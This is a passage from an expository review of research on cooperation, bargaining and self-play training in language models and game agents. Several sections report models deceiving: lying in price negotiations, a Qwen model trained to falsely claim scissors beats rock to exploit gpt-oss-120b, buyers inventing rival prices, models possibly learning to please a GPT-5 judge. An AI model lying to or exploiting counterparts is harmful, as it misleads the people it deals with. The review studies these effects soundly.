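The last five rows show reasoning models, all of which contributed less than the two chat models. o1-mini's written explanations included the point that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. But o3-mini contributed more on average when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence against the idea that reasoning itself causes selfishness. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

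Llama contributed as much as people did, but it gave about 17 rewards for every punishment, while people punished more often than they rewarded. Relying on rewards works in a group where everyone contributes, but it may be a weak defence against a determined free rider. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested groups of four that mixed GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1. Reasoning reduced both giving and the punishment of selfish players, and o1 lowered a group's cooperation even when some of its members were GPT-4o.

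The contrast between chat models and reasoning models has since faded. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. In single-round games, all the models consistently defected, with or without reasoning. Their stated reasons mostly concerned their own payoffs.

The same models cooperated far more when the rules rewarded cooperation. Contracts and mediators worked best. A contract in the prisoner's dilemma might require anyone who defects against a cooperator to give that player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the partner does. Repeating the game also helped, but much less when the models kept meeting new partners.

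De Melo and colleagues also found that models respond to the rules of the game. In their "harmony game", where cooperating is always the most profitable choice, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were matching a partner's behaviour or bad reputation. Their successors, all reasoning models, cooperated every time. Reasoning seems to help a model work out when cooperation is profitable, though the two generations also differ in their training data, size and human feedback. Reasoning doesn't make a model selfish in general, since the successors also cooperated with generous partners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

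### Concessions in bargaining

A negotiator can also be too agreeable and make concessions without asking for any in return. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that models could mostly state what the other side wanted but rarely used this knowledge to trade one concession for another. Instead, they accommodated the latest request, and opening offers strongly influenced the result. A template for proposing exchanges made their offers clearer but no more effective. This is another case of models having good literal theory of mind but poor functional theory of mind.

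*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave some negotiators a stronger position, such as a better alternative or less time pressure. The models conceded more when their position was stronger, although a sensible negotiator would concede less. They opened with extreme prices regardless of their position. The models seem to have learned these habits from how negotiations usually sound, and to pay little attention to who needs the deal more.

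The best models nevertheless get good results. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses exercises from negotiation courses at a leading American business school. The "pie" is the joint gain from making a deal compared with having no deal. Negotiators can make it bigger by trading issues they value differently, and can also compete for a larger share.

GPT-5 first bargained with students over the price of a property, where the total gain to be split is fixed. In 68 sessions, it took 60.3% of the gain on average and the students took 39.7%. In a job negotiation with several issues, held after the students had been coached on that kind of problem, they took 53.8% and GPT-5 took 46.2%. With 40 sessions, this difference could easily be chance. GPT-5 therefore beat trained students at haggling and roughly matched them in the more complex task, though all the students came from one school.

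In another job negotiation, Zhu and colleagues paired students with students and models with copies of themselves, and measured how much of the maximum joint value each pair created. Some models also ran with a "harness", a set of prompts that made them track the other side's preferences and plan each round.

| Pairs | Without harness | With harness |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 87% | – |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% |
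| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 86% |

The harness added no training, so Claude and Gemini must already have had some bargaining ability that they weren't using. It is also easier in one respect for a model to agree with a copy of itself, since both sides are likely to propose similar deals.

Lying was common, though models could get good results without much of it. AI judges put the rate of lying at about 11% for Grok 4 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models lied more when they were negotiating only over price, probably because claims about costs and rival offers are hard to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% in negotiations over several issues and 50% in price bargaining. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the value being negotiated, about 2 percentage points for a difference in lying of one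 standard deviation.

### Stronger models against weaker ones

If more capable models increase the total value of a deal, everyone could gain, but a more capable model may also take a larger share. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues examined this in over 5,000 games with more than 30 models. In groups of up to ten, the models divided items, negotiated treaties or decided which public projects to fund. The researchers measured capability mainly by a model's rating on LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena.

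More capable models raised the joint gain but also took more from weaker partners. As an invented example, suppose two weak models would split 12 points evenly. Replacing one with a stronger model might raise the total to 16 but change the split to 11 for the stronger model and 5 for the weaker one. The pair would gain 4 points overall, but the remaining weak model would get one point less than before. Zhang and colleagues found that the change from fair to exploitative play happens within the range of current leading models.

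Researchers need a standard of fairness to call a split exploitative. For the first two games, a thesis version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) uses the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains over no deal. In the earlier example with the book, hats and balls, Deal 1 gives 10 × 9 = 90 and Deal 2 gives 10 × 6 = 60. Deal 1 is therefore fairer, and a player who gets Deal 2 accepted has taken more than a fair share.

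The versions of the study differ on where exploitation is worst. The thesis reports the strongest signs of it in item division and treaties, but the later conference abstract describes treaty bargaining as the game least affected by gaps in capability. The conference version also reports that extra reasoning did not reliably improve bargaining. Another abstract of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that greater capability did not always bring better results in highly competitive games.

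*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) supports the main finding, since stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently earned more than weaker ones such as GPT-4.1 mini. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, disagree about the cause. In their negotiations between buyers and suppliers, which company made a model was a better predictor of who would gain than the model's capability rank. If that holds more widely, each company's choice of demonstrations and feedback may matter more than its model's capability.

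Instructions mattered even more. Liang and Xu varied how patient the prompt told a model to be, and this setting accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split. The models reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations but took about three rounds, compared with a game-theoretic benchmark of 1.25. Because delay reduced the gain available to share, the models lost between 21% and 34% of it.

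## Cooperation and bargaining after multi-agent reinforcement learning

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, which includes self-play, several players learn at once. When training rewards each player only for its own score in a social dilemma, all of them usually become selfish, even if they started out cooperative.

### Why independent learners stop cooperating

Take single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used before: 2 each for joint cooperation, 1 each for joint defection, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects. One player cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q. The first player's average payoff is

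V₁ = 2pq + 3(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 2q

The player's own cooperation lowers this payoff at a rate of 1, and the partner's cooperation raises it at a rate of 2. But the player controls only p, so its gradient points towards less cooperation whatever the partner does. The same is true of the partner's gradient.

Suppose both players cooperate 90% of the time and average 1.9 points per round. Cooperating earns a player 1.8 on average and defecting earns 2.8, so a policy gradient makes defection more likely. By the time both always defect, each earns 1 point per round, having gained 0.9 from its own switch to defection and lost 1.8 from its partner's.

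Having one model play both sides does not avoid this in ordinary self-play, which credits each side's moves only with that side's points and treats the copy's moves as fixed. Training therefore follows the slope of −1, even though the payoff with p = q is 1 + p, which rises with cooperation at a slope of +1.

A designer can reverse the slope by changing the payoffs. If each player also receives λ times its partner's points, as in the bargaining experiments by Liao and colleagues, the slope becomes −1 + 2λ, so training in this game favours cooperation when λ is above 0.5.

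Repeating the game encourages cooperation only if the partner reacts strongly enough. Let d be how much likelier the partner is to cooperate after the player cooperates than after the player defects. Defecting gains 1 point now and loses an average of 2d points in the next round. If training gives the next round 90% of the weight of the current one, cooperating is better only when d is above 0.56. Tit-for-tat has a d of 1, but two models that hardly react to each other have a d near 0, and both learn to defect before reciprocity can develop. A player could still gain in the long run by rewarding its partner's cooperation, because the partner would learn to cooperate more. The ordinary update doesn't account for this effect, because it happens in the partner's training and not in the game.

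### Greedy language models after ordinary self-play

Researchers have known since the 1990s that small networks trained in this way tend to defect. Language models might have been different, because they start with cooperative habits from human text and post-training. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of four to eight billion parameters. The models played three games of ten rounds each:

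- **The prisoner's dilemma**, with the two moves renamed A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise it.
- **Split No-Comm**, in which two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Both know what each item is worth to the other.
- **Trust-and-Split**, in which two players exchange one message each and then divide ten coins. Each player holds a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other.

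In Trust-and-Split, each player asks for a number of coins. If the requests add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. If only the player with the winning hand asks for coins, that player earns 100 points and the other earns 0, an average of 50. If both ask for all ten, they get five coins each and earn 50 and 5 points, an average of 27.5. The player with the losing hand therefore gains 5 points by asking for all ten, but the other player loses 50. Both players hold the winning hand equally often in the long run, so both would do better by asking for coins only when they hold it.

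All the models ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model at first earned more than greedy play would, but lost that advantage during training. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before becoming greedy, while Llama and Gemma started badly and moved directly to greedy play. Models trained on Trust-and-Split told each other honestly which hand they held, but then asked for all the coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, since the other copy was going to ask for all the coins too.

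Rewarding each player with the sum of both players' points (λ = 1) produced nearly perfect cooperation between copies, which earned 49.9 points each. But a greedy model exploited these cooperators, earning 50.6 points per round while they earned 17.5.

### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues wanted models that cooperate with cooperators and resist exploiters. They adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which three of them had earlier developed with other colleagues for small networks. A move's advantage is how much more a player earned from that point on than it earned in comparable games. Ordinary training multiplies the update for a move by the player's own advantage. Advantage Alignment multiplies it by

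Cₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ · A²ₜ · Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

where the sum runs over the earlier rounds k < t.

- A¹ₜ is the player's own advantage in round t, as in ordinary training.
- A²ₜ is the partner's advantage in the same round. It is positive if the round went better than usual for the partner.
- The sum adds up the player's own advantages in earlier rounds. It is positive if the player has been doing well, which in a social dilemma usually means that the partner has treated it well. The factor γ, which is 0.9 or 0.96, gives recent rounds more weight.
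- β sets the strength of the added term, and β = 0 gives ordinary training.

For example, suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9 and there was only one earlier round. Suppose also that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the player and +2 for the partner, and defecting has an advantage of +1 for the player and −2 for the partner.

| Player's advantage in the last round | Credit for cooperating now | Credit for defecting now |
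|---|---|---|
| +2 | −1 + 3.24 = 2.24 | 1 − 3.24 = −2.24 |
| −2 | −1 − 3.24 = −4.24 | 1 + 3.24 = 4.24 |

Training therefore reinforces cooperation after good treatment and defection after bad treatment, much like tit-for-tat.

The added term comes from assuming that the partner favours moves that earn it more points. When the player is kind in this round, the partner's earlier moves earn the partner more points. If those moves also helped the player, the player benefits when the partner repeats them. The formula therefore credits the player for influencing the partner, which the ordinary update does not do. Training requires knowing the partner's rewards, but the finished model plays without this knowledge.

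The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split for versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of rewards | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Sum of rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

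A greedy player earns 30.0 points against the Advantage Alignment model, well below the 41.6 that two such models earn together. A self-interested opponent therefore does better by cooperating, and a new model trained only for its own points against a frozen copy of the Advantage Alignment model learned to cooperate.

A Qwen model given the same training against a much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at low reasoning effort, learned to exploit the larger model. The Qwen model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and gpt-oss-120b accepted this. Models trained by ordinary self-play were honest about their hands, so the lying seems to have come from training against an opponent that could be fooled and never learned from being fooled.

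The last row shows that the Advantage Alignment models took somewhat more than half of the points from partners who cooperated unconditionally, so they were not simply kind. This fits the method, which is designed to influence a partner's behaviour, because a partner that cooperates regardless needs no influencing.

The method is also fragile. Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play, so the other six must have averaged about 46 points for the overall average to be 41.6. With the same settings, all three runs on Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down and produced malformed output. If β is too large, players can exploit the added term by doing badly, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive number. Instructing the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two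 games.

### Varied partners

In training with Advantage Alignment, the model played half of its games against earlier versions of itself. Every run with β = 0 still ended in greedy play, so this variety was not enough by itself. Earlier versions of a model that is drifting towards defection probably differ too little from one another.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) found a kind of variety that does work without any special term in the update. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, they trained small neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. Each fixed strategy was a set of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learners had to work out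 from an opponent's moves what kind of player it was.

Learners trained on this mixture came to cooperate with each other, under two different learning algorithms. They defected if they trained only against another learner. They also defected if the researchers told them at the start which opponent they faced. To explain this, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in three steps:

1. They trained a network only against the random strategies. It learned to identify its opponent and adapt to it within a single game.
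2. They froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned extortion: it induced the adaptive one to cooperate while taking the larger share of the points.
3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within games and then through the changes in their parameters, until both cooperated.

An adaptive partner cooperates or not depending on how the player behaves, and the player benefits from cooperating only if its partner reacts in this way. A learner that already knows its opponent's identity does not need to watch what the opponent does, and a learner that does not react to its partner's behavior gives that partner no reason to cooperate.

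The researchers hope the result will carry over to language models, which already adapt to what they read in a conversation. However, the models that Piche and colleagues trained could also do this, and they still became greedy. The ability to adapt may not be enough without partners that make adapting worthwhile. The Google experiment used networks that had no language and knew only one game, so its half-and-half mixture may not suit a model that negotiates in English. The cooperation also depends on each side being able to pressure the other, so it gives little protection to a partner that can't retaliate.

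### A judge that scores relationships

*One Model, All Roles* (OMAR), a Microsoft project, obtained cooperative behaviour from self-play without any of these devices. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B played every role in scenes from SOTOPIA, a collection of social situations in which each character has a goal, a background and a secret. In one scene, a farmer wants $2.00 a pound for apples and a shopkeeper wants to pay $1.50. Each character could speak up to five times. GPT-5 then scored each character, and the model received that score as its reward.

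The researchers then had the trained model converse with the original one. It did moderately better on the criteria used in training and much better on new ones, especially seeking compromise. It also improved in empathy and looking for mutual benefit. For example, a character who wanted fried chicken promised a friend who preferred healthier food a trip to a salad bar the next day. The researchers conclude that collaborative strategies can emerge even when the characters' goals conflict.

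But the goals were only part of the reward. GPT-5 scored seven things: achieving the goal, being believable and gaining knowledge (each from 0 to 10), keeping secrets and obeying social rules (each from −10 to 0), and relationship and financial benefit (each from −5 to 5). If all seven count equally, the goal makes up a seventh of the possible range. A character who insists on getting their way might score 9 for the goal and −2 for the relationship, a total of 7. One who compromises might score 6 and 3, a total of 9. Both characters can have a good relationship score, so the training game was mixed-motive even where the goals were directly opposed. GPT-5 also gave partial credit for partly achieved goals, which further favours compromise.

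The model therefore probably learned to cooperate from the judge's scores, and self-play gave it practice in doing so. The practice may also have mattered. An earlier model, SOTOPIA-RL, was trained on the same criteria but with rewards for single utterances, and it did worse than the OMAR model on both sets of criteria. However, the two methods differ in more than the length of the interaction. Self-play with a reward for the goal alone would have separated the two effects, but the researchers did not try it. They also used a GPT-5 model for the final scores, so the trained model may partly have learned to write what such a judge scores highly.

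Their experiment with Werewolf was closer to a pure game, since the reward depended on which side won. Training raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves who survived had supported each other's claims in 41% of cases, compared with 32% for those eliminated earlier. This shows at most that teamwork is correlated with survival, because it compares players within the games, not the model before and after training. Werewolves also share a payoff, so supporting a teammate is in each one's own interest.

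Even here, training was less free of supervision than the term "self-play" suggests, because the researchers needed a judge to keep it from failing. A win rewards all of the winning side's turns, including the bad ones, and one side wins even when everyone plays poorly. The models began to repeat the game's instructions and mix languages. The researchers had GPT-5 check each turn for natural language, some reasoning and correct format, and a turn that failed earned no reward of its own. They also started from good human examples and stopped training when too many turns failed the check or the model's output became increasingly random.

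### Assistants that give away too much

An assistant that bargains for a user can also be too accommodating. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, another Microsoft project, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that friendly and helpful models often reveal a client's private information and give way at the first sign of resistance. In an online marketplace game, an untrained four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model disclosed the buyer's maximum price or budget in 62% of its opening messages. Its first offer averaged 96% of that maximum, leaving almost no room to bargain.

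The SocialRL method rewards a model only for how good the final outcome is for its client, on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate version of the small model was trained for each of six games. The table compares these versions with two of OpenAI's models.

| Game | Before training | After training | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
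| Second-hand goods (Craigslist) | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Job contract | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Online marketplace | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

On average, the trained models matched GPT-5.2 despite their small size, but GPT-5.5 was still well ahead, mainly in scheduling and the two price games. The trained models also became more willing to refuse. In the scheduling game, the share of conversations that ended in a meeting fell from 92% to 74%, while the share that secured the client's favourite slot rose from 16% to 38%. (The starting figures here come from a model trained on the marketplace game.)

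In the Craigslist price games, reinforcement learning improved the buyer only after it had been trained on demonstrations. The untrained buyer opened below its own target price in only 3% of games, so reinforcement learning had almost no low offers to reinforce, and training with it directly failed. After demonstrations, the buyer opened low in 71% of games. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 78% and made the buyer concede more slowly. In one example, with a listing price of $275 and a target of $209, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid $275, while the trained buyer opened at $150, refused $250 and settled at $190.

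The demonstrations also raised the share of the buyer's messages that cited prices elsewhere from 4% to 30%. The game supplied no such prices, so the model was inventing some of them. As in the bidding games, a reward based only on the outcome does not discourage such inventions.

This training improves the client's results, which is different from teaching cooperation. In the price games, the buyer's and seller's shares of any deal add up to 1, so a better price for one is worse for the other, and a seller has less to gain from dealing with the trained buyer than with the original. In the games with several issues, better trades could benefit both sides, but Hua and colleagues report only the trained side's results.

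SocialRL does not name the counterparts that its models trained against. Its system can work with local models, commercial models or scripted players, and some of the final tests used three unnamed opponents. SocialRL is therefore evidence about reinforcement learning in bargaining, but it may not involve self-play. The choice of counterpart can matter a great deal. In *IB-RL* (2026), models trained on Deal or No Deal against one fixed counterpart reached agreement with it in 86–90% of games, but with copies of themselves in only 46–56%. They had probably learned to wait for the other side to give in. Training both sides raised agreement between copies to about 71%, and agreement with unfamiliar counterparts to 95–98%.

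Skill carried over mainly between games with a similar structure, which suggests that negotiation games don't all teach the same general bargaining skill. Training on Craigslist raised the marketplace score by 0.32, and training on the marketplace raised the Craigslist score by 0.18. Training on scheduling lowered the Craigslist score by 0.15 and the job-contract score by 0.17. When the researchers trained a single model on all six games in turn, they put scheduling first so that later stages could reverse the losses it caused. This order reached an average of 0.63, compared with 0.56 for an order designed to be bad.

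Hua and colleagues also tried to teach theory of mind directly. Before and after each move, the model had to write down what the other side wanted and how it would respond. They tested this on four of the games, without reinforcement learning.

| Version of the small model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.454 |
| Untrained, told to write these guesses | 0.353 |
| Trained on GPT-5.2's moves | 0.500 |
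| Trained on GPT-5.2's moves and guesses | 0.546 |

Asking the untrained model to write guesses about the other side made it perform worse, but training it on good examples of these guesses made it perform better. Across the trained versions, those that predicted the other side's next move more accurately also earned more, while accuracy about the other side's preferences made little difference. This may explain why models that can state what a counterpart wants often fail to use that knowledge, since they also need to predict how the counterpart will react to an offer. However, this evidence is correlational, and the written guesses may have helped partly by giving the model more room to reason. Comparing them with equally long reasoning about something else would test this.

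### Whether game skill transfers to other tasks

Self-play would be more useful for social skill if it taught something beyond the games. Two projects tested whether it does, mostly with mathematics and science exams.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play three zero-sum games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 "expert" games. The table shows average scores on eight reasoning tests.

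| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation for every model, but the expert games came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rather than from people, so the result is little evidence of how self-play compares with learning from human examples. The gains were also much larger for the base models than for the two that had already been post-trained. The base models were probably learning, in part, to reason step by step and give a usable answer, which the others could already do.

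The negotiation results support this reading. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 16% of games in the simple negotiation. After self-play on all three games it won 33%, but an ordinary instruction-tuned model that Liu and colleagues included for comparison won 46%. The self-play model did better in Truth and Deception, a game it had never practised, winning 84% of games compared with 76% for the instruction-tuned model.

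In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the negotiation game with a cooperative one, Hanabi. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and the players give one another hints to build up a shared score. They trained Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, a small version of Hanabi, or all three, then placed copies of each trained model in two existing systems for answering exam questions, one in which the copies debate and another in which they work together.

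| Self-play on | Average score, debating | Average score, working together |
|---|---|---|
| No games | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Small Hanabi | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three | 76.0 | 82.2 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games teach skills for debate and cooperative games teach skills for teamwork. The debate scores fit this, but a model trained on poker did exactly as well in teamwork as one trained on Hanabi. A model trained on tic-tac-toe scored 50.5 on the small Hanabi game, close to the 55.6 scored by the model trained on that game. The games may mostly teach general habits, such as planning ahead and making legal moves, whether or not the players' interests conflict. However, in an analysis of failed debates, the model trained on all three games ignored the other participants less often, which is some evidence of a more social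 effect.

Both projects found that models learned more from an opponent that changed during training than from a fixed one. A tic-tac-toe model trained against a fixed expert became better at tic-tac-toe than the self-play model but worse at Hanabi. A Kuhn poker model trained that way scored 0 on every other game. Neither project tested whether its models would cooperate when defecting would have scored higher. A model can win at poker and give good hints in Hanabi without being willing to give up a point to help a partner.

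### The payoffs, partners and judges that favour cooperation

The simplest way to get cooperation from self-play is to train every model on the players' combined reward. This suits a team of models that work for the same owner and never meet outsiders, because no model on the team gains by exploiting another. It is unsafe for models that represent different people, because a greedy opponent can exploit them, as happened to the sum-of-rewards players.

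Such models need to earn their own points in repeated games with partners who respond to how they are treated. A copy learning from the same points does not respond this way by default. Researchers have so far made up for this by rewarding the model for influencing its partner or by training it with partners that use many different strategies. Advantage Alignment, which takes the first approach, has the better evidence for language models, though mainly on one model family. The evidence for varied partners comes from small networks. Neither method produces generosity towards the defenceless, so a designer who wants that has to include it in the reward.

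A judge can reward such generosity, along with tact, honesty and other qualities that games don't score. But the judge's scores then define cooperation, and they have all the weaknesses of human or AI feedback. For example, a judge reading a friendly conversation may not notice that one side gave up something it valued. For bargaining, the safest reward probably combines points computed from both sides' private values with a judge's check on honesty, because points alone can reward a model for inventing prices. None of the experiments described here tested that combination.

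## Whether skill learned against copies carries over to people

A model in self-play practises with partners that share its habits, but it will later deal with people who don't. Whether its skill carries over depends largely on the game. In theory, the skill is guaranteed to carry over when two players have opposed interests, but not when they have interests in common.

### The zero-sum guarantee

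In a two-player zero-sum game, there is an average payoff that the first player can secure whatever the opponent does:

v = max over π of min over π′ of R(π, π′)

Here R(π, π′) is the first player's average payoff when it plays strategy π and the opponent plays π′. A minimax strategy guarantees the first player an average payoff of at least v. In a balanced game, where neither side starts with an advantage, v is 0, so a player with a minimax strategy never loses on average, even to a person whose style is new to it.

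Self-play leads towards such strategies because a copy exploits any weakness, and training then removes that weakness. The simplest methods can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back, but better ones converge. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that self-play could in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory.

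An opponent's mistakes can't hurt a minimax player in a zero-sum game, but a partner's mistakes can hurt a program when the two share a payoff. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the zero-sum game, the program's best move should earn it 3 points, and it gets 7 when the person replies badly. In the shared-payoff game, the program makes the move that could lead to 8 points, but the person replies badly and the program gets 1.

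### Two signals and two conventions

Players with shared interests can fail even if neither makes a mistake. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. The first player knows which door it is, but can only flash a red or a blue light. The second player sees the light and opens a door. Both get 1 point if they find the prize and 0 if they don't.

Suppose that people use red for left and blue for right. Let p be the probability that the first player signals this way, and q the probability that the second player reads the signals this way. Their average payoff is

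pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The payoff is 1 if both players always use the human code (p = q = 1) or both always use the opposite code (p = q = 0). The first player's payoff changes with p at a rate of 2q − 1. If the second player starts at q = 0.55, this rate is +0.1 and training moves the first player towards the human code, whereas at q = 0.45 the rate is −0.1 and training moves the first player away from it. A small chance difference at the start can therefore decide which code the copies adopt.

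A person always has q = 1, so the payoff with a person is p. A model that learned the human code scores 1, and a model that learned the opposite code scores 0, which is worse than the 0.5 it would get by guessing. Further self-play won't correct this, because the model already has a perfect score with its copy. With ten doors and ten lights, there are 3,628,800 possible codes. A randomly chosen code agrees with the human code on one door in ten on average, which is no better than guessing.

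Real games have many such conventions. Carroll and colleagues mention programs that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi together and used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. Bakhtin and colleagues consider language the clearest case, since programs that learned to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not develop English.

### Negotiation and Overcooked

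Lewis and colleagues encountered this problem in 2017, when two negotiating models that learned together drifted away from human language. To prevent this, they froze one model and gave the other a round of imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. The second model could still converse with people, but it lost much of its advantage when negotiating with them. The strongest version, which also simulated possible continuations before choosing a message, averaged 8.3 points against the frozen imitator but only 4.6 against people, about the same as the imitator scored against people.

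Some of the learned tactics suited only the imitator. The model often repeated the same demand in new words, which worked better on the imitator than on people. It also began messages with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had learned from the human dialogues that partners rarely keep bargaining after a message that opens this way.

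Carroll and colleagues studied pure cooperation in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soup. They trained small neural networks, not language models. Some learned by self-play, and others learned to work with a model that imitated human players, which was trained on about half of the roughly 16 games recorded for each kitchen. The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with a second model of human players, which was trained on the remaining games and not used to train any of the agents.

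The researchers then recruited 60 people as partners. The agents trained with the human model scored higher in three of the five kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, and waited for soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one. In another, they moved as if everyone would walk round the counter in one direction, and kept colliding with people who went the other way.

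The human model may have helped just by exposing the agents to more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) found in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that variety alone can help a lot. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and saved each at the beginning, middle and end of training. A new agent then learned to cook with all 96 versions. Because these partners never changed, the new agent had to adapt to them, including the least trained.

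In a study with 114 people, this agent delivered more soup than agents trained by self-play or with a human model, and people preferred it as a partner. Without the unfinished versions, average deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7. The comparison with the agent trained with a human model is less conclusive, because that model had learned from half of a data set that contained only five games per kitchen.

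Varied partners can also teach selfish learners to cooperate, but these partners differ only in the ways that training produces. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. All its training partners had played for the game's points, so none had shown it such a preference.

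Later methods produce more useful variety in training partners. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), a new agent scored 38% higher with people than the previous best method in a complex simulated kitchen, but not in a simpler one, where both probably scored close to the maximum.

### Diplomacy agents held close to human play

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Only one can win outright, but players can hardly make progress without helping each other. Bakhtin and colleagues used the version without messages, in which players can signal their intentions only through their moves.

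An earlier program, DORA, shows how much the number of players matters. It learned by self-play without human data and became better than people at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, it did well with copies of itself but badly with other players. The full game is also zero-sum, since the players divide a fixed total score, but the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games doesn't extend to seven players who can form alliances.

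Bakhtin and colleagues first trained a model, τ, to imitate human players. In self-play, each player then maximised

R(π, others) − β · KL(π ‖ τ)

This is the human-feedback objective with game points in place of the judge's score and a model of human play in place of the starting model. In the example with the two lights, suppose τ flashes red for the left door 90% of the time. The KL term is then −log 0.9, or 0.11, for a player who always flashes red for left, and −log 0.1, or 2.30, for one who always flashes blue. Both codes earn 1 point with a copy, but with β = 0.1 the penalty reduces this to 0.99 for the human code and 0.77 for the opposite code, so the objective favours the human convention.

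A strong penalty would also make the program repeat people's mistakes. The researchers' program, Diplodocus, therefore modeled each player using a range of β values, from low to high, and chose its own moves with a low one. In effect, it predicted that others would play more or less like people and searched for a strong reply.

In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, each game had one program and six people, so an equal share of the score would be 14.3%.

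| Program | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker penalty | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best reply to imitated people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

Each program played 50 games, too few to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people or than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. Starting from human play was not enough by itself, because programs that began as imitators still drifted away from people's moves during self-play when they had no penalty for doing so.

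### Ten rounds of self-play, then human partners

Language models start with English and many other human conventions, so self-play might harm them less. Liao and colleagues tested this by having people play the bargaining game with versions of GPT-3.5 they had trained. They invited 60 online workers, paid them mainly by the points they earned, and collected 1,175 dialogues.

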